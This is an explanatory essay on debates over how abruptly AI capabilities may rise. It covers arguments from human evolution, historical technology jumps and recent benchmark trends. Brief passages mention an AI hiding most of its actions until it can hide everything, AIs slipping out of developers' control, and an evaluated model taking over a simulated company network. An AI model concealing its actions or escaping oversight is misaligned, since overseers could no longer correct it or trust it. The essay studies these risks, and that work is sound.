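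Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart led a team that built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. The team demonstrated hypertext, email and video conferencing in 1968, but it never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky replied that the difference lay largely in how much a competitor's output improves the competitor itself. Engelbart's team improved its tools, but its engineers still had the same brains.

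### Whether other AIs could copy the improvement

Hanson also objected to the example of the apes. In a comment on *Surprised by Brains*, he pointed out that useful genes seldom cross from one species to another. When an improvement to the brain arose in the ancestors of humans, chimpanzees could not acquire it, and it could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, innovations also spread through imitation and conversation, which limits the advantage of whoever has them first. In a post of 16 November 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson observed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its earliest rivals, whereas the victories of farming and industry were much less lopsided. He thought the later victories were less lopsided mainly because information leaked more easily.

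Yudkowsky answered that AIs would improve their own minds, whereas a person cannot buy a better cortex and install it. Even if AIs traded such improvements with one another, humans could not use them. Hanson then asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach other AIs, and why an AI with such discoveries would choose war over trade.

Yudkowsky's answer explains how humans might fall behind AIs, but not how one AI would leave all the others behind. Hanson's objection therefore counts against foom, which is local by definition, but much less against a sudden jump that many AI systems share.

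### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the American AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the most influential answer to the chimpanzee argument. He argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution hardly ever selected them for it. Selection favoured whatever helped them survive and breed as chimpanzees, and quite simple changes might have made them much better at science or at accumulating culture. Selection also cannot favour a skill just because distant descendants will need it. It acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation even if the group gains a lot.

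In Christiano's view, evolution smoothly improves the traits that selection currently favours, while other traits can change abruptly. But AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful all along, so usefulness should rise smoothly. The commenter who brought up the 50-fold mutation gave the example of a physics student who needs abstract algebra for general relativity and, after years of related mathematics, learns it very quickly. The student's ability would jump in algebra but not in physics. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2022).

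Ngo's post is a reply to this argument. He agrees that chimpanzees have fairly good general cognitive skills, such as memory, and fairly good social skills. They lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. He considers three explanations and gives a rough probability that each is the most important.

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | Bearing on AI |
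|---|---|---|
| It is of little use without near-human cognitive and social skills | 40% | Favours a sudden jump |
| Selection did not directly favour it | 45% | Favours Christiano |
| It is too complex to acquire without those other skills | 15% | Favours a sudden jump |

To support the first explanation, Ngo cites research on how faithfully animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for about 1/(1 − p) rounds of copying. That is 10 rounds when p is 90 per cent, 20 when it is 95 per cent and 100 when it is 99 per cent. A small gain in accuracy can therefore make culture much more valuable, much as the last layer made Fermi's pile critical. If this explanation is right, the jump would have happened even if selection had favoured culture from the start.

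The second explanation has some support, since language is useless to an animal with nobody to talk to, and listeners risk being lied to. But Ngo notes that other kinds of cooperation have overcome similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives.

Ngo also doubts that developers will do as much better than evolution as Christiano supposes. He gave only a 30 per cent chance that they would continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. As an example of an oversight, he cites AI researchers' dismissal of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critical study of early ones, in 1969. An idea that arrives late may also have a larger effect if it makes better use of computing power that has grown in the meantime. The commenter replied that this misses Christiano's point, which is that evolution was selecting for something other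 than intelligence, not that it was bad at selecting. To restore the analogy, Ngo would have to show that developers are not selecting for intelligence either.

Ngo's best answer to that is what he calls capabilities misspecification. Developers may want useful systems but train them on tasks that are easy to measure, hoping that the skills will carry over. His example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict text. Usefulness would then be a by-product of training, much as technology was a by-product of selection among apes, and it could jump for the same reason. Ngo found Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing", and writing the post made him only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

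In the comments, Ngo proposed an experiment to distinguish the two views, in which someone would breed monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect their progress to be much smoother than ours was. Ngo leaned slightly the other way. The disagreement has lasted partly because nobody can run the experiment.

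### Yudkowsky's restatement in 2021

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in a written discussion published in November 2021 as *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*. He conceded that progress in generality should look "at least somewhat different" when developers aim for it, but he thought Christiano had overlooked what human evolution shows about minds. Our ancestors were selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, not for building nuclear reactors, yet they evolved a brain that could learn chemistry, metallurgy and physics. Because natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them, Yudkowsky argued that some fairly small change to an ape's brain must make it able to learn a great many subjects at once.

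He was also much surer by 2021. In 2008 he had written that the gap "lightly suggests" a threshold, but now he wrote that the history of human evolution "tells us this or very strongly hints it". He cites much the same evidence about apes in both years, so his greater confidence seems to come from elsewhere, partly from his reading of how AI had developed since 2008.

His restatement answers one version of Christiano's argument. If a small change can produce such breadth, that remains possible even though evolution found the change by accident. But even if the route from a chimpanzee's brain to a human one was short, AI starts from somewhere else and its route may be longer. Yudkowsky acknowledged this possibility for gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections. He said it could master shallow patterns across many subjects without the deeper generality of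 an ape, and might follow a smoother path. He also found it "very plausibly true" that the first truly general AI would be weaker than a human. He expected the developers to respond by giving it perhaps 100 times as much computing power, and thought it might not stay weak for long.

### Culture as the cause

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks both sides have put the jump in the wrong place. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Pope argues that brains in the human line improved smoothly, and that culture then let people use abilities their brains already had. The "sharp left turn" of the title is a sudden increase in an AI's general ability that leaves its developers unable to control the AI.

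Without culture, nearly all of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, because its offspring inherit only its genes. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second. That comes to about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, in which evolution makes one adjustment to the species. If even one part in 10,000 of this learning survives in a culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genes do. These numbers are guesses, but even if the ratio is 100 times too high, culture still advances about 1,000 times as fast.

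Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, and so no billionfold reserve of learning that could suddenly become available. They put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training millions of small models for a long time, deleting them all and then slightly adjusting the design. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power to tune the design of GPT-4, its 2023 model, as it used in the final training run.

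Jan Kulveit, a Czech AI safety researcher, replied in 2023 that nobody understands the rise of human culture well enough to draw this conclusion. Many other animals pass on information without genes. Songbirds learn songs from their elders, and young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching adults. If culture was already widespread, its arrival cannot explain why only humans advanced so quickly, and some further threshold may have been involved. Pope has debated this objection more than once. Humans also seem to have become good at general reasoning and at accumulating culture at around the same time, and this coincidence needs explaining. Pope's theory explains why progress was fast once it began, but it does not fully explain why it began with humans.

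A commenter replied instead that AI could jump without any such reserve. One developer's training run might produce new abilities because of a better algorithm, or because the system had begun to learn on its own. Pope accepts that a fast takeoff could happen in other ways, such as AIs speeding up AI research or seeking out the data they need to learn new skills. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and easier to study in advance on weaker systems.

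### The luck of observers

All of these arguments treat human evolution as a fair sample of how minds develop. In 2012 the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a reason to doubt that. Suppose general intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion, and there are many billions of planets. Everyone who wonders how hard it was to evolve will live on one of the few planets where it did, so they will find it in their own past whether it was likely or almost impossible. This weakens the common argument that general intelligence cannot be very hard to build because evolution produced it without foresight. Even if their intelligence came from the mutation that changed 50 things at once, their history would seem ordinary to them.

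How far this weakens the argument depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Every such observer has intelligent ancestors, so our having them is little evidence that intelligence arises easily. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers like them exist. More such observers exist if intelligence arises easily, so the original argument largely holds.

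Shulman and Bostrom also pointed to abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses and crows learn and remember well, though their last common ancestor with us had nothing like their brains. Human observers could have existed even if octopuses had never become clever, so octopuses' cleverness is better evidence that such abilities evolve fairly readily. But this evidence doesn't cover the step from an ape's abilities to a human's, which is the subject of the argument about chimpanzees. Only one surviving line has taken that step, and everyone who studies it belongs to that line.

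### Evolution in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returned to evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but they used it mainly to argue about what an AI would want. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and left many descendants, but humans now eat sweeteners with no calories and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI may likewise not end up wanting to do what its developers trained it to do. Pope had already rejected this comparison in 2023. He argued that people in the ancestral and modern worlds learn different things over their lifetimes, so they are more like two separately trained systems than one system in new surroundings.

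The older argument remained relevant. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that it still relies on a sudden jump when it warns that humanity will get only one chance, but offers little argument for such a jump. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems before they build one that could kill everyone.

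## The case for continuous AI progress and the record of past jumps

Hanson has argued since 2008 that AI is unlikely to arrive in one sudden step, because large improvements usually consist of many small ones. He calls the issue "lumpiness", meaning how much of the progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones.

### Hanson on lumpiness

In *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), notes from an interview with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was looking into risks from AI, Hanson describes the brain as a large collection of different modules, several of which may take part in a single task. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving one. If a hundred modules contributed equally, doubling the output of one would raise the total by only 1 per cent. Hanson thinks that living things, economies and large programs all improve mostly through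 small changes to many details. He compares an insight about intelligence to a firm's invention. Google's software gave it a big advantage in its own industry, but a small one relative to the world economy.

This resembles gradualism in biology, though Hanson argues mostly from economics and software. His interviewers suggested that a few insights could instead give an AI a general way of learning, which would then produce all the complicated detail by itself. Language models have turned out rather closer to the interviewers' view than to Hanson's, since one broad training method yields translation, programming and mathematics in the same model. But that method also took many small improvements to develop.

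Hanson gave his evidence on lumpiness in September 2019, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. He pointed out that in every field, most academic papers receive few citations and the most cited ones account for a fairly small share of the total. The performance of the best locomotives also rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human players at Go, was a lump, but no bigger than others in 70 years of computing. The locomotives are better evidence than the citations, because citations measure how many researchers mention an idea rather than how much it improves a machine.

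Lumpiness affects how much warning people get. If AI were to arrive all at once after an average wait of 200 years, the chance of its arriving next year would be one in 200. If it instead needs many small steps, its arrival date should fall closer to the average, and the chance of its arriving next year is much lower. Hanson found this reassuring because he thought the average wait was long. In 2012 he had used AI researchers' estimates of their own progress to put human-level AI at least a century away, and in 2019 he still thought it would take that long.

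Progress since then has undermined those estimates. By late 2026, AI had solved nearly all of a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems and had broken into a hardened simulated company network without help. Neither achievement amounts to human-level ability at everything, but a wait of another 90 years is now very hard to defend. Hanson could still be right that progress comes in many small steps, since such steps can follow one another quickly. His mistake was to expect progress to continue at the pace researchers had reported.

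### Christiano's weaker versions

Christiano's argument in *Takeoff speeds* relies on competition. Many people are trying to build powerful AI, and a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and it will already be very useful. He therefore predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. What he calls a "slow" takeoff would still require growth of about 19 per cent a year over those four years, several times the recent rate.

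Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a weaker version of a technology may exist without having a proportionate effect. An hour before Fermi's reactor became self-sustaining, it was very nearly so but produced no useful power. AlphaGo added little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. Yudkowsky also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. These cases show that effects can jump when the underlying technology does not. But he chose them because they fit, and judging how often this happens requires a wider record.

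### Hopeful monsters in the history of technology

Economic historians have had a similar argument about the Industrial Revolution, and one of them, Joel Mokyr, borrowed openly from Goldschmidt. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), he distinguishes microinventions, which improve existing techniques, from macroinventions, which open up a new line of technology. These correspond to Goldschmidt's small mutations and macromutations. Mokyr calls macroinventions "hopeful monstrosities" because they make new things possible but work badly at first. He later suggested that Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 might qualify as a hopeful monster even if biology has no examples. In a passage from the book that Crawford (2023) quotes, Mokyr writes that economics has trouble explaining macroinventions, just as genetics by itself does not explain new species.

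Mokyr's hopeful monsters can survive more easily than Goldschmidt's, because people can keep a poor machine going while they improve it, whereas a mutant animal has to feed itself from birth. Newcomen's engine wasted most of its fuel, but it pumped water out of coal mines, where fuel was cheap, and engineers spent decades refining it. This pattern is closer to Gould's version of the theory, in which many smaller changes follow the large one. An invention can therefore be new in kind without causing a jump in any measure of performance.

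Mokyr himself raises the main objection to borrowing Goldschmidt's idea for technology. In *Natural History and Economic History*, Mokyr (2000) points out that mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, while inventors look for something in particular. The better inventors understand the natural processes involved, the fewer useless attempts they make. They can also combine ideas from any number of earlier techniques. Fisher's argument against large mutations assumes that changes go in random directions, so it doesn't apply to inventions.

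### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, is the largest attempt to find out how often technologies jump. The researchers collected past records for a measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and estimated how fast it had been improving. They then worked out how many years early each new record had come:

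size of jump = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly progress − years since the old record.

They called a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and a longer one large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record lay well outside any plausible continuation of it.

Superconductors are a good example. They carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and researchers have kept looking for ones that work at warmer temperatures. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and stood at just over 30 degrees above absolute zero in 1986. The following year, a ceramic called YBCO raised it past 90. That gain of about 60 degrees would have taken some 146 years at the old rate but took one, so the jump put progress roughly 145 years ahead of the earlier trend. The group's own figure is 140 years. Progress afterwards averaged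 5.7 degrees a year, about 14 times the earlier rate.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers extend the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against steady or exponential growth in the size of warships, it came about 400 years early. But warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

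### Ten jumps of more than a century

The group examined 37 trends, or 38 by another of its counts, and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
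| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
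| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBCO, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 |

Another 53 events caused smaller or less robust jumps. Five of these jumps were robust but moderate, and the other 48 occurred in trends too short or uneven for the jump to be clear. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in a trend. That fits Hanson's picture of a few big advances among many small ones.

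Some of the ten were less impressive than their size suggests. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 in other measures. Fifteen trends had at least one sharp and lasting change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump.

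Transatlantic flight is an example of steady progress producing a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic until 1919. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The first aeroplane to make the crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record crossing speed jumped even though aeroplanes had improved gradually for sixteen years.

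Two of the trends concerned AI: the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the error rate in a photograph-labeling contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. Neither contained a jump of more than ten years. AlexNet is often credited with starting the boom in neural networks, but the contest had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

### How common jumps are

About a third of the trends had at least one large robust jump. The chance of such a jump in an ordinary technology is probably lower, because AI Impacts mostly chose trends in which its researchers or others already suspected one. It therefore treats the figure as a loose upper limit.

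In 2020 a forecaster tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The forecaster judged that 19 had undergone a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 (24 per cent) seemed to have had a big jump. Perhaps a third of those, or 8 per cent of the 50, would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large robust jump.

This list is a fairer sample, but the judgments are rougher because they rely mainly on encyclopedia articles. A member of AI Impacts pointed out that the group had studied eight of the same technologies. The survey rated seven as plausibly having big jumps, while AI Impacts had found jumps in only three. The forecaster put the chance of a large robust jump in AI at about 30 per cent, but admitted that this was not a principled estimate.

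### What AI Impacts concluded about AI

AI Impacts does not expect AI to be an exception. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group considers about a dozen arguments for a large jump around the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. It finds none of the arguments convincing, including the one from apes, but still calls the question open.

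One argument for a sudden jump is that once developers build one human-level system, they can run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replies that the copies will replace slightly worse software, which people will also have copied widely. Another argument is that AI may improve itself in a feedback loop. AI Impacts replies that such loops are common and rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else. A third is that intelligence may depend on one simple idea that nobody has found yet. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple ideas before, but jumps are still rare.

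That last reply relies on an "extremely low base rate" of jumps. The group assumed this rate when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. After the longer search, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". The reply about copies is less affected by this change, because it explains why a jump would not occur.

### Smooth and abrupt measures of AI

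The same dispute arose over language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as multi-digit arithmetic, at which smaller models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo showed that the scoring often created the effect. If a model gets no credit unless every digit is right, its score stays near zero while it gets more digits right, then rises sharply. When the three researchers gave credit for each correct digit, scores rose much more gradually as models got larger.

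A 2025 study by Rosie Zhao and colleagues suggested that both sides were partly right. The team trained many copies of the same small models from different random starting points. On some tasks, each copy either learned the skill or largely failed to, and the share that learned it rose gradually with model size. An individual model can therefore make a real breakthrough even though the chance of one changes smoothly with size.

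Broader measures of AI rose quickly through 2025, and the rise steepened, but without an obvious jump. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months among the newest models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many benchmarks into one index. Late in 2025 it estimated that the best models' scores had been rising nearly twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. These figures leave out the models of 2026.

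AI Impacts' standard is hard to apply to trends this fast. At one doubling every seven months, ten years contain about 17 doublings. To count as even a moderate discontinuity on METR's measure, a new model would have to handle tasks about 145,000 times as long as expected. If the trend predicted one-hour tasks, the model would have to handle tasks that take a person about 70 working years. A far smaller jump could still be too fast for anyone to prepare for.

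Progress looks much more abrupt on tests with a floor and a ceiling. FrontierMath is Epoch's set of very difficult mathematics problems, and the best score on Tier 4, its hardest level, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Steady improvement can produce a rise like this. If the odds of solving a problem went up by about 61 per cent every month, a score of 5 per cent would become 18 per cent after three months, 48 after six, 86 after ten and 97.6 after fourteen. The rise is steepest in the middle because the problems are all very hard, and a model that can solve some of them is close to solving most.

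The contrast was even sharper on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network. In December 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it completed. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An attack of this kind needs a long chain of steps, and one failure can end it. The table shows a made-up attack with 20 steps, each with the same independent chance of success.

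| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A model whose success rate on each step of a long attack rises from 80 to 99 per cent goes from almost never completing the attack to usually completing it. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so actual completion rates will differ from this calculation. The results fit either a modest improvement at every step or a sudden gain in one crucial skill.

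### Whether thresholds matter more than trends

Someone defending a network may care little which of these happened. An attacker may do little damage after 19 of 20 steps but controls the network after completing the last. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2021 about AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The first version was a precursor to the second, but only the second was accurate enough to start replacing other methods. He also argued that an AI able to hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting.

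AI Impacts has a partial answer to this. If a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets travelled faster than 500 metres a second, gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly jump. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they were vastly more powerful for their weight but not clearly cheaper for an explosion of a given size. But the argument works only if people know where the threshold is and are paying to reach it. It is less reassuring about an ability that developers did not set out to create, or one whose harms fall on other people.

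Some thresholds are predictable. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aeroplane in the 1950s. Grace thinks anyone watching rockets improve could have forecast the jump of 1957. The equivalent for the simulated network would be a record of how many steps each earlier model completed before it failed.
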